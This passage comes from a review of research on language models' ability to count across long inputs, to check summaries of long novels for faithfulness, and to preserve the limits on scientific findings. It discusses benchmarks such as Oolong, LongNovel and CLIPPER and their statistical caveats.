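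Three other people who knew the books then judged 100 of the items. They got 82% right and gave a sound reason in 79% of cases. The best average F1 score for a model on the same items was 0.65, against 0.82 for the humans. Yu and colleagues emphasise this gap of more than 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7% of the items right, so the gap in accuracy was smaller, at about 13 points.

The gap in reasoning was much larger. Among the systems whose explanations Yu and colleagues checked by hand, only 43% to 51% of answers were both correct and soundly reasoned. In one item about *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the young warrior Taishi Ci rescues Wu Anguo, an officer from Beihai, who gives him a classic work on strategy. The annotators rejected this because the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. One model also rejected it, but because Wu Anguo appears only at the battle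 of Hulao Pass and so, it claimed, had no connection with Beihai. In fact, he was fighting there for Beihai. As with NoCha's correct labels and wrong explanations, scoring only the answers would have missed this mistake.

However, no model in this study read a whole novel. Each had to rely on memory, a web search, or 40 retrieved passages totaling about 20,000 tokens, while the books average about 408,000. Retrieval lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 68.7% to 63.3%, and putting the passages into story order slightly lowered GPT-4o's score. The results are good evidence that a few passages are not enough for this kind of question, but they don't show how well a model would do with the entire book.

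### Counting across a long input

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing claims about trends. Half of it uses lists of short texts, such as phone messages that are spam or genuine and app reviews that are positive or negative. Each text has a date and a user number but no label, so the model has to work out the labels to answer questions about the entire list. For example, it may have to determine whether spam was more common before a certain date than after it, or in how many months positive reviews outnumbered negative ones. The lists range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

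Each text is easy to label on its own. Bertsch and colleagues removed the few texts that two weaker models both got wrong, because one mislabelled text can make many answers wrong.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. The right answers came from fans' handmade records of the dice rolls and spells. These questions are closer to the ones raised by a summary of a long story, because the transcripts don't divide neatly into items. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later, or decide afterwards that an event went differently.

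| Model | List, 8,000 tokens | List, 32,000 | List, 128,000 | One episode (55,000) | Three episodes (175,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |

Every model did much worse on longer inputs, partly because some questions went unanswered. On lists of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and described the rest as impossible or impractical. It got 52.8% of its attempts right, compared with 44.5% for GPT-5, which attempted 83%. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its output limit while reasoning. A refusal scores zero, and so does a wrong answer unless the question asks for a number. In a summary, however, a false trend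 does far more harm than a missing one.

To find out why the models failed, Bertsch and colleagues gave four of them the correct label for every text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains weren't consistently larger for longer lists. The models therefore failed mostly at picking out the relevant texts and adding them up, and labelling errors were a minor part of the problem.

Newer results look similar. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 entire lists of the same kind, and it scored 72% at 10,000 tokens and 48% at 320,000. On RULER, an older test that mostly involves finding planted facts, the same model scored between 93% and 95% at every length. Each length had only 30 list questions, so the exact list scores are uncertain, but the contrast is clear enough to show that a model can be very good at finding a fact in a long text and still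 be poor at counting across it. No scores on the list test seem to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Letting a program do the counting

If a model counts poorly, a program can do the counting. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores the text outside the model. The model is given little more than the text's length and opening, and writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece, and stores and combines the answers. On 50 Oolong questions of about 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the text directly and 56% to 58% with this method.

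When GPT-5 could write code but not call a model on the pieces, it scored only 36%. A likely reason is that code can count labels but is bad at assigning them. The texts in this part of Oolong are questions, and the model has to read them to sort them by the kind of answer they need, such as a place, a person or a number. The evidence is thin, though, because a 12-point difference is only about six questions, and another model, Qwen3-Coder, improved even without the extra calls.

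Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, went further and gave each piece to a separate agent with its own tools. They compared their results with earlier ones on 199 questions about lists of up to 4 million tokens:

| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the entire list | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Call a model on each piece | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| One coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
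| A separate agent for each text or group of texts | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| A separate agent for each text or group of texts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

The first four rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the method. GPT-5's score still fell from 100% on the shortest lists to 67% on the longest, and it was 69.3% on questions that ask for a number.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the low score on numbers partly to the scoring rule. A count that is off by *e* scores 0.75 to the power of *e*, so an error of one scores 0.75 and an error of ten about 0.06. This is more generous than accepting only exact answers, but it is a poor guide to claims about trends. An error of ten in a count of 1,000 rarely matters for a trend, while an error of one can matter when two years are nearly equal. Questions about which of two things is more common are closer to such claims. GPT-5 scored 89.3%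 on those, though there were only 28.

Totals from separate pieces can't always be added, either. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, give the example of counting how many different users reported an error in a log file. Adding the totals from two parts of the file would count someone who reported errors in both parts twice. Similarly, if 12 characters tell a lie in the first half of a novel and nine in the second, the total is 21 only if no character lies in both halves. If five do, the total is 16. If the chunk summaries keep only the counts and drop the characters' names, a later merge can't correct for the overlap.

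Song and colleagues avoid double counting with a compact record of identities that doesn't grow with the length of the text. Adding the same identity again leaves the record unchanged, so records from different segments can be merged safely. On 174 matched questions, this method beat direct reading by 63 percentage points for a Qwen model and 56 for a Gemma model. It works only if every item has an identity that a program can recognise. User accounts in a log have one, but in a novel the program would first have to identify Carver and Roman Kitt as the same man.

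Splitting the text also works less well when it has no natural divisions. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a way to run code on the *Critical Role* transcripts, with up to five steps per question. The model scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. More elaborate splitting can also cause problems. *Recursive Language Models* reports its best Oolong score with three levels of calls. But *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found in a reproduction with two other models that deeper levels led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and long delays.

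### How small labelling errors change a trend

When a program does the counting, wrong labels make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Their effect on a trend depends more on whether they are spread evenly than on how many there are.

Suppose a company receives 500 messages a year, of which 100 are complaints in the first year and 80 in the second. A model labels each message, and a program adds up the labels without error. The model misses 5% of the complaints and wrongly labels 5% of the other messages as complaints. In the last two rows, it wrongly labels 10% of the other messages in the second year, perhaps because customers have started sending requests for help that sound like complaints.

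| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints | 100 | 80 |
| Complaints the model finds | 95 | 76 |
| Other messages it labels as complaints | 20 | 21 |
| **Reported total** | **115** | **97** |
| Other messages it labels as complaints, at 10% in the second year | 20 | 42 |
| **Reported total** | **115** | **118** |

In the first case, both totals are too high, but the direction of the trend is still correct. If *m* is the share of complaints the model misses and *f* the share of other messages it wrongly labels as complaints, the reported change is the real change multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. Here the reported change is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Evenly spread errors therefore make a trend look weaker but don't, on average, reverse it.

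In the second case, the model reports a small rise in complaints, although they fell by a fifth. It still labelled 929 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so a reader who spot-checked 20 labels would probably find one or two mistakes and might reasonably trust the rest, even though the reported trend is false.

Chance alone can also hide or reverse a small trend. If complaints had fallen only from 100 to 95 and the errors were independent, even errors of 5% would make the reported total stay the same or rise in slightly more than a quarter of cases.

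Errors can also cancel out. A model that misses 20 of 100 complaints and wrongly counts 20 other messages still reports 100. The total is right, but a claim about who complained, or what they complained about, could easily be wrong.

The same arithmetic may apply to character arcs. To judge whether a character becomes colder, a reader in effect labels her scenes as kind or cold and compares the early ones with the late ones. The reader can get the arc wrong even when most labels are right, if the mistakes cluster in one part of the book. For example, a model that has just read a cruel scene might label the next few ambiguous scenes as cruel too. None of these studies tested this.

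### From answering a question to writing a summary

These tests are easier than summarising in one important way, because the question specifies what to look for. A question about whether complaints rose or fell makes it clear that the model should compare the two years. When summarising 1,000 messages, the model also has to select which trends to mention, and it can mention one without counting anything. It could therefore write "complaints fell steadily" on the basis of a few messages, even if it is capable of the full calculation. It could also avoid the risk of error by leaving the trend out, which a question doesn't allow.

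Bertsch and colleagues chose questions with short answers because long texts such as summaries are hard to grade. This makes the scores reliable, but it doesn't test how models choose what to include in a summary. *Attention Flows* (2026) examined this choice by matching sentences in human and model summaries of 150 novels to the chapters they cover. The models' summaries differed systematically from the human ones in how they drew on the novels, which the study describes as a bias that existing tests of long inputs can't detect. A different emphasis can distort a novel's arc, though it isn't an error in itself.

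The results apply better to checking a summary than to writing one. It is already clear what to count in the claim that complaints fell from one year to the next, so a checker can turn it into a question almost exactly like those in Oolong. For lists, the best way to answer is to label each item separately and have a program count the labels. To check "complaints fell steadily", the program would need a total for every month.

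## Detecting false summaries as novels get longer

A novel has no neat items that a program could count, as it could count the complaints in a list of messages. Most people who want to check a summary of a novel will therefore give a model the text and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful. It would be useful to know how quickly this check becomes less reliable as the text grows. NoCha's scores showed no clear effect of book length, but its books also differ in many other ways.

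*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, varies text length by joining neighbouring chapters from 29 Chinese novels and from the English books in BOOKSUM into texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The test set has 600 summaries, 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Half the summaries at each length are false. The checker reads the text and the summary and gives a score from 0 to 5, where a score below 3 means it judges the summary unfaithful.

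The false summaries have two sources. GPT-4o and two open models, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-32B, summarised some of the texts and made mistakes in doing so. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored these summaries separately, then Gemini 3 Flash read both assessments and decided which summaries were false. For the rest, models planted errors in accurate summaries written by people. Judging from the researchers' counts, 156 of the 300 false summaries contain planted errors and 144 contain mistakes the models made while summarising.

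### Accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

These are the balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Checker, with the full text | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
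| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |

In this test, accuracy often fell as the text got longer, but not for every model. The researchers conclude that both commercial and open models do worse with length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two older DeepSeek models did. However, GPT-5.2-chat did better at 64,000 tokens than at 16,000 before falling back, and DeepSeek-v4-flash improved with length.

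The changes are also uncertain. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude, 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat and 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a change as large as Claude's about one time in eight, and the smaller changes for the other two models are even less certain. The difference between DeepSeek-v4-flash and Claude at 100,000 tokens is more certain.

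Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because neighbouring test items can share half their chapters. The researchers started each new text near the middle of the one before to get more items from each novel. The mix of errors also changes with length. Planted errors account for 61% of the false summaries at 32,000 tokens but only 40% at 100,000, so a checker that finds planted errors easier to detect than other errors would seem to get worse with length even if length made no difference.

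As in NoCha, checkers differed in the kind of error they made. Claude and DeepSeek-v3 both scored 0.670 at 100,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-v3 accepted 98% of the faithful summaries and caught only 36% of the false ones, while Claude caught 68% of the false ones and rejected about a third of the faithful ones. Length also affected the checkers differently. The share of false summaries that DeepSeek-v3 caught fell from 58% at 16,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000. GPT-5.2-chat caught as many false summaries at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000, but the share of faithful summaries it rejected rose from 20% to 30%.

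The position of the summary in the instructions affected Claude's score more than the length of the novel did. The table shows scores with the summary after the text. Putting the summary first lowered Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.670 to 0.480, but lowered GPT-5.2-chat's by only 0.03. Scores can fall below chance because answers without a usable score counted as wrong. Claude once wrote a long synopsis of a crime novel, for example, and gave no verdict on the summary. A small Llama model scored 0.000 at the two longer lengths for similar reasons, so those scores don't show whether it could spot an error.

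Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have released new models since these tests. No LongNovel scores seem to have been published for those models, so the table is a poor guide to how well the best current checkers can detect false summaries of novels.

### Whether a planted error needs the whole novel

The researchers argue that their errors require checking across chapters and can't be found by local fact-checking. Their instructions for planting errors suggest otherwise for most types:

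| Type of error | What the model had to do | What would usually refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Swap two characters' roles, or give someone the wrong place or title | One passage |
| Number | Change a quantity, age, date or sum | One passage |
| Relationship | Turn a teacher into a father, for example | One passage |
| Inversion | Make a positive statement negative, or the reverse | One passage |
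| Event | Change what someone did or how it ended | One passage |
| Order | Swap two events | The passages with both events |
| Cause | Reverse cause and effect, or link unrelated events | Both events and whatever connects them |
| Fabrication | Add a sentence about something that never happens | The entire text |

Two annotators checked a sample of 204 summaries by hand. Of the 238 error labels in that sample, 144 (61%) belong to the first five types. These types cover claims that depend on a single passage, so a longer document only makes the passage harder to find.

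Detecting errors of order and cause may not require comparing distant parts of the novel either. The model that planted them was given only a summary and a list of names and numbers, not the novel. The summary seems to have covered one chapter-sized unit of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the events the model swapped could be a few pages apart. Fabricated events, like the confrontation between Patricia and June that one *FABLES* reader rejected, are the clearest exception.

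The only evidence for checking across chapters is one example in an appendix. One chapter has a first-person narrator who kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. A later chapter introduces Su Qin, who wakes up in bed after getting drunk at a nightclub. The false summary says that Su Qin knelt at the grave. To reject this, a checker must work out that the narrator and Su Qin are different people, which neither passage establishes alone. This is a good example of an error that depends on distant chapters, but the researchers don't report how many others are like it.

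The appendix's examples of individual error types are much more local, and checking each one takes at most a page of the source text. In one, John Dashwood's wife in *Sense and Sensibility* persuades him to provide generously for his sisters, when in the novel she talks him out of it. In another, an examination hall holds more than 26,000 candidates instead of more than 20,600.

The type of an error doesn't fully determine its scope, though. In one novel, an emperor sends 70,000 soldiers to a war in the south and leads 40,000 to put down a rebellion. A summary says he put down the rebellion with 70,000, and DeepSeek-v4-flash gave it full marks. A checker that searches the text for 70,000 will find it, but a later scene with a different army refutes the claim. This is a number error, but it works the same way as the quotations that fit a claim without establishing it.

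Some types of error were also much harder for checkers to detect than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.8% of number errors but only 36.3% of order errors, and errors of order and cause were generally the hardest. A rejection counted as a success only if the model's explanation identified the actual error. These results are the best evidence in the study that claims relating several events are harder to judge, but they are indirect because the researchers did not record how far apart the events were.

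The real errors could include more whole-document claims, since the models that made them were given the full text. But other models judged whether each summary was faithful. If all three missed a false claim about a character's development, the summary went into the test as faithful, and a better checker that caught the error would be marked wrong. Humans checked about a third of the test set.

The marking rules leave out other claims of this kind by design. They count simplified motives, reasonable inferences and broad descriptions of events as faithful. This makes sense because a summary has to simplify, and it keeps disputes of taste out of the labels. But a summary could also reduce a complicated motive to a misleading one without anyone marking the claim as false.

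The researchers found that models sometimes couldn't connect a series of specific actions or conversations to a correct generalisation about them, and so rejected the generalisation. This weakness directly affects the checking of whole-document claims. A checker with it would object to "she grows colder" because the claim doesn't appear in any one sentence, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected to the benevolent ghost in NoCha. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and their printed examples of faulty reasoning are simpler. In one, a model missed that a summary had given one character's psychic talent to another.

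### Checking the summary piece by piece

*LongNovel* also tried a form of retrieval. It cut the summary into segments of about 75 characters, without breaking sentences, and matched each segment to the part of the novel it seemed to describe. The matches had to follow the order of the novel. A model then judged each segment against a window of text around its match. If the model found an error, it checked the segment again with the full text, and if the segment failed again, the whole summary counted as false.

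| Checker | Full text, 64,000 | Retrieval, 64,000 | Full text, 100,000 | Retrieval, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.680 | 0.510 | 0.670 | 0.500 |

GPT-5.2-chat did about equally well both ways. DeepSeek-v3's accuracy fell to chance because it rejected nearly everything, including 92% of the faithful summaries at 100,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to an accumulation of small mistakes. Suppose a summary has 50 segments and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of faithful segments. If these mistakes are independent, a completely faithful summary will pass only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). Larger segments improved DeepSeek-v3's accuracy, which fits this explanation. Anyone who checks a long summary claim by claim faces the same problem, so it is better to look at the individual verdicts than to reject the summary after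 one failure.

This test is hardly comparable with the retrieval tests in *FABLES* and NoCha, where the checker saw a small part of the book and did worse on average than with the full text. The windows here were much wider, and an average call contained about 59,000 tokens of a 100,000-token text. GPT-5.2-chat's result shows that a good checker can manage with somewhat more than half the novel at a time, but not that a few passages are enough.

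### Training a checker on claims with known answers

A general-purpose model has had little practice at comparing claims with whole novels. Training could provide it, but the training examples need reliable labels, and people who have read the books are too expensive to supply thousands of them. *CLIPPER* gets around this by generating the claims from outlines. The researchers used 479 public-domain novels averaging 90,000 tokens, and proceeded as follows:

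1. GPT-4o summarises each book in a few paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlines each chapter, with a synopsis, up to seven main events and a list of characters. The outlines come to about a tenth of the length of the book.
2. For a book-level claim, Claude picks two or three related events from at least two chapters and combines them into one sentence. For a chapter-level claim, it takes the events from a single chapter.
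3. Claude also writes a false version that differs in one detail, and an explanation that cites the relevant chapters.
4. A model removes duplicates, which eliminates 59.4% of the claims, and GPT-4o checks the rest against the outlines.
5. The model in training receives the full novel and a claim, and learns to produce the explanation and the verdict.

When Claude wrote claims from the outlines, 83.3% were free of problems, compared with 26.9% when it worked straight from the full text. Most of the improvement came from better chapter references, fewer duplicates and fewer giveaways such as direct quotations. Invalid claims still made up 9.1% of those written from outlines, down only slightly from 11.5%, so some labels in the training and test data are probably wrong.

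Training on 16,000 of these claims had a large effect on small models:

| Model | *CLIPPER*'s own test, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

These are pair accuracies, as in NoCha. The trained models got about three quarters of the pairs right in *CLIPPER*'s own test but only about a third of the pairs that readers had written for NoCha. The best model on NoCha at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 67.4%. The researchers suspect that NoCha's readers asked about details too small to appear in a chapter outline. A trained checker's score on claims made in the same way as its training data is a poor predictor of its score on other claims.

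*CLIPPER* also allows a direct comparison by evidence scope. The researchers trained two further versions of ProLong, one on the 8,000 book-level claims and one on the 8,000 chapter-level claims, and tested both on 500 pairs of each kind:

| Trained on | Book-level pairs correct | Chapter-level pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Book-level claims | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Chapter-level claims | 78.2% | 80.2% |

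One version scored 0.4 points lower on book-level claims than on chapter-level claims, and the other scored 2.0 points lower, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Training on chapter-level claims gave better results on both kinds than training on book-level claims. It also beat training on all 16,000 claims (79.2% against 75.0% overall). The researchers think models this small can't learn the more complex reasoning that book-level claims require.

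Another explanation is that the book-level claims don't require much more reasoning. They join two or three specific events, and the instructions forbid interpretations and generalisations. A checker has to find every event to confirm such a claim, but can usually refute the false version by finding only the detail that Claude changed, such as a metal bed where the novel has a jelly-like one. The distance between the events made no consistent difference either. Accuracy was highest when they were 40,000 to 60,000 tokens apart, and about ten points lower at shorter or longer distances.

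Few claims in the data depend on a whole story, but one that does slipped past the instructions. It says that Jacques, a character in John Esten Cooke's *The Youth of Jefferson*, consistently uses pastoral themes to express his love. The trained Llama model cited a conversation about shepherds in chapter 2 and a walk through an orchard in chapter 17, and concluded that he does so throughout the story. Two scenes fit the claim but don't establish that he does so consistently. The untrained model's answer cited no chapters, but it mentioned the need to consider whether the pattern held throughout the text. The researchers present the trained model's answer as better because it is more specific. But this claim depends on the whole text, and after training the model cited two scenes in place of that consideration.

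Most of the trained models' remaining errors were false claims that they accepted, which is a more dangerous mistake for someone checking a summary than rejecting true claims. On the book-level pairs, the Qwen model accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones.

Fine-tuning also helped in *LongNovel*. Training Qwen3-32B on 5,354 summaries of texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens raised its score at 100,000 tokens from 0.580 to 0.720, so the improvement carried over to longer texts. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 0.480 to 0.760, slightly above GPT-5.2-chat.

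Part of this gain may come from learning what planted errors look like. At the four lengths, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught 60, 63, 27 and 25 false summaries, and the test contains 48, 61, 27 and 20 with planted errors. There are no separate scores for planted and real errors, but a checker that caught nearly all the planted errors and few of the real ones would produce similar counts. The results of training without planted errors are also consistent with this explanation. At 16,000 tokens, that training raised the score only from 0.590 to 0.605, while adding planted errors brought it to 0.775. At 100,000 tokens, where real errors are more common, training without planted errors reached 0.680. Determining whether the models learned to recognize planted errors would require testing them on errors from another source, as *CLIPPER* did by testing its models on NoCha.

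Other recent work on trained checkers has mostly used shorter texts. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on generated examples with explanations, then rewarded it for correct verdicts and good explanations. It beat GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks, so a checker doesn't have to be large. The checker in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) reads at most 32,768 tokens, including its instructions, and ignores the rest of the document. It would read only about the first quarter of an average novel, so it couldn't reliably check claims about how a character changes. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a checker that reads full documents, but it was tested on documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, also with planted errors. The researchers built that test because they thought existing ones didn't require reasoning over long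 texts.

Training on short texts doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for training on novels. *CLIPPER* reports that ProLong, when trained on claims about stories averaging 742 tokens, got 63.0% of the pairs right on its own test and 24.1% on NoCha, well below the scores of the version trained on novels.

### Where in the text the evidence lies

A checker that reads a whole novel may still give more weight to some parts than others. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* tested both summaries and checkers for this bias. The researchers had models summarise sets of documents, or scientific papers cut into sections, and matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it. In four of six collections, the summaries were most faithful to the first and last documents and least faithful to those in the middle.

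Five of the six collections are short, averaging about 800 to 7,600 words. The sixth is closer to a novel in length, at about 88,000 words, and its results are less uniform. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it. At this length, moving the most important documents from the beginning to the end raised the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries from 62.7% to 84.6%.

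Attempts to correct the imbalance had little success. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents helped in two of five collections. Hierarchical merging, which should give each part equal attention, made the summaries less faithful overall.

All these models are old, and newer evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) still found weaker coverage of videos in the middle of the input, even when longer summaries were requested. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that the order of news articles made almost no difference to summaries by small Gemma and Llama models. The video study measured what the summaries covered, and the news study measured word overlap and political balance, so neither tested faithfulness. In *CLIPPER*, the trained checkers were not less accurate for events in the middle of a book. They got about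 82% of pairs right for events in the first two fifths and 78% for events in the last fifth.

Automatic checkers are also sensitive to document order. In the 2025 position study, GPT-4o judged summaries that people had already labelled, with the same source documents in different orders. Reordering them changed its accuracy by as much as 7.8 points, although that largest change was an improvement and came from a collection of only 90 summaries. Averaged over five collections, balanced accuracy was 61.7% with the most important documents in the middle and a little over 63% with them at either end. The effect is small, and GPT-4o wasn't a good checker in any order.

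The researchers recommend checking a summary sentence against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the documents can't affect the result. In their tests, this was almost as accurate as giving GPT-4o all the documents at once (63.3% against 64.1%). They also used this method to measure the faithfulness of the summaries.

The rule suits claims that depend on a single passage, but it can reject true claims about the whole document and accept false ones. For example, no single chapter supports the full claim that a character is kind at first and cruel by the end, so the checker may reject it even if it is true. The claim that she is cruel, however, gets a high score from one chapter in which she is cruel, even if she is kind in the other thirty.

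## Overall conclusions of scientific papers and other non-fiction

A research paper states its conclusion, usually in the abstract and again at the end, while a novel rarely states its theme. A model can copy the paper's conclusion instead of working it out, so the conclusion should be easier to get right than a claim about how a character develops. A summary is more likely to leave out the limits on it, such as who took part in a trial, what dose they took and how long researchers followed them.

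Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models drop these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four in wide use at the start of 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and LLaMA 2) and six current in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek). Of these summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals, and the other 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

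Two coders sorted every text by how it worded its results. A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

- It is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- It reports a result in the present tense, which extends a finding about one sample to the here and now.
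- It recommends an action, for instance that doctors should offer a certain therapy.

A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it had a generalised conclusion and its abstract had none. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

The newer models summarised the 100 medical abstracts in response to up to three requests. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the shares of abstracts they overgeneralised:

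| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

The highest possible score was 80%, because 20 of the abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. LLaMA 3.3 therefore broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts it could have. The opposite change, from a generalised conclusion to a restricted one, happened in at most 7% of cases.

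These headline rates in effect measure how often a summary gives a result in the present tense when the abstract doesn't, not how often it makes a false claim. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also report each feature separately, and the number of overgeneralisations always equals the number of summaries that switched from past to present tense, probably because generics are in the present tense by definition.

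Some of these changes are harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 put this in the present tense, writing that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Other changes matter more. One abstract described a vein procedure as safe and feasible in patients with no conventional surgical option, and DeepSeek called it a safe and effective treatment. New recommendations were rare, appearing in 1 to 10 of every 200 summaries by the older models.

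Generics can mislead even when they seem harmless, because people disagree about what they mean. For example, "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could mean that statins do so in most patients, in all patients, or only on average. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently.

### From a 26-week trial to a safe and effective drug

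One of the abstracts reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in youths with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The drug had no effect on body-mass index. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes.

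| Part of the claim | What a checker needs | Where a paper would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| "effective" | The doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks | The concluding sentence |
| "safe" | The side effects, the number of patients and the length of follow-up | Results and methods |
| "youths with type 2 diabetes" | Whom the trial accepted and whom it turned away | Methods |
| "treatment option" | How far the researchers think one trial should guide doctors | Discussion |

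The concluding sentence is enough to show that the summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. But that sentence doesn't mention safety, so a checker can't use it to confirm or refute that part of the claim. The checker would have to find the side effects and weigh them against the number of patients and the length of the trial, because even a trial with no serious side effects is weak evidence about harms that are rare or take years to appear. LLaMA couldn't have done this, since it had only the abstract.

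One passage can also mislead a checker if the researchers' own conclusion is too broad. Of the 100 abstracts from the science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as their standard and didn't judge whether the evidence justified it. A summary that repeats a researcher's overstatement therefore counts as accurate by that standard, and a checker who finds the matching sentence in the abstract will agree. The checker would find the problem only by comparing the conclusion with the methods and results.

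### Asking for accuracy

Across the models, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's rate more than doubled, LLaMA 3.3's hardly changed and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

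More specific instructions may work better than a general request for accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. For science papers, they told the models to keep sample sizes and not to strengthen hedged statements. They also tried a one-sentence request on 120 documents of all five kinds in the study. Human summaries were more faithful than the models' 74% of the time with the short request, 68% with the detailed instructions, and 64% when the models also checked and revised their drafts. With 120 documents, these differences could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the detailed instructions made the summaries less faithful.

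### Experts and press offices

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

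The 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, though Peters and Chin-Yee describe it as "nearly five times more likely" and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it in similar terms. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries contained one, which is less than twice as many. The combined figure also doesn't describe any particular model, because the gap was much wider for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than for GPT-4 Turbo, and half of the article summaries came from three runs of the older ChatGPT-4.

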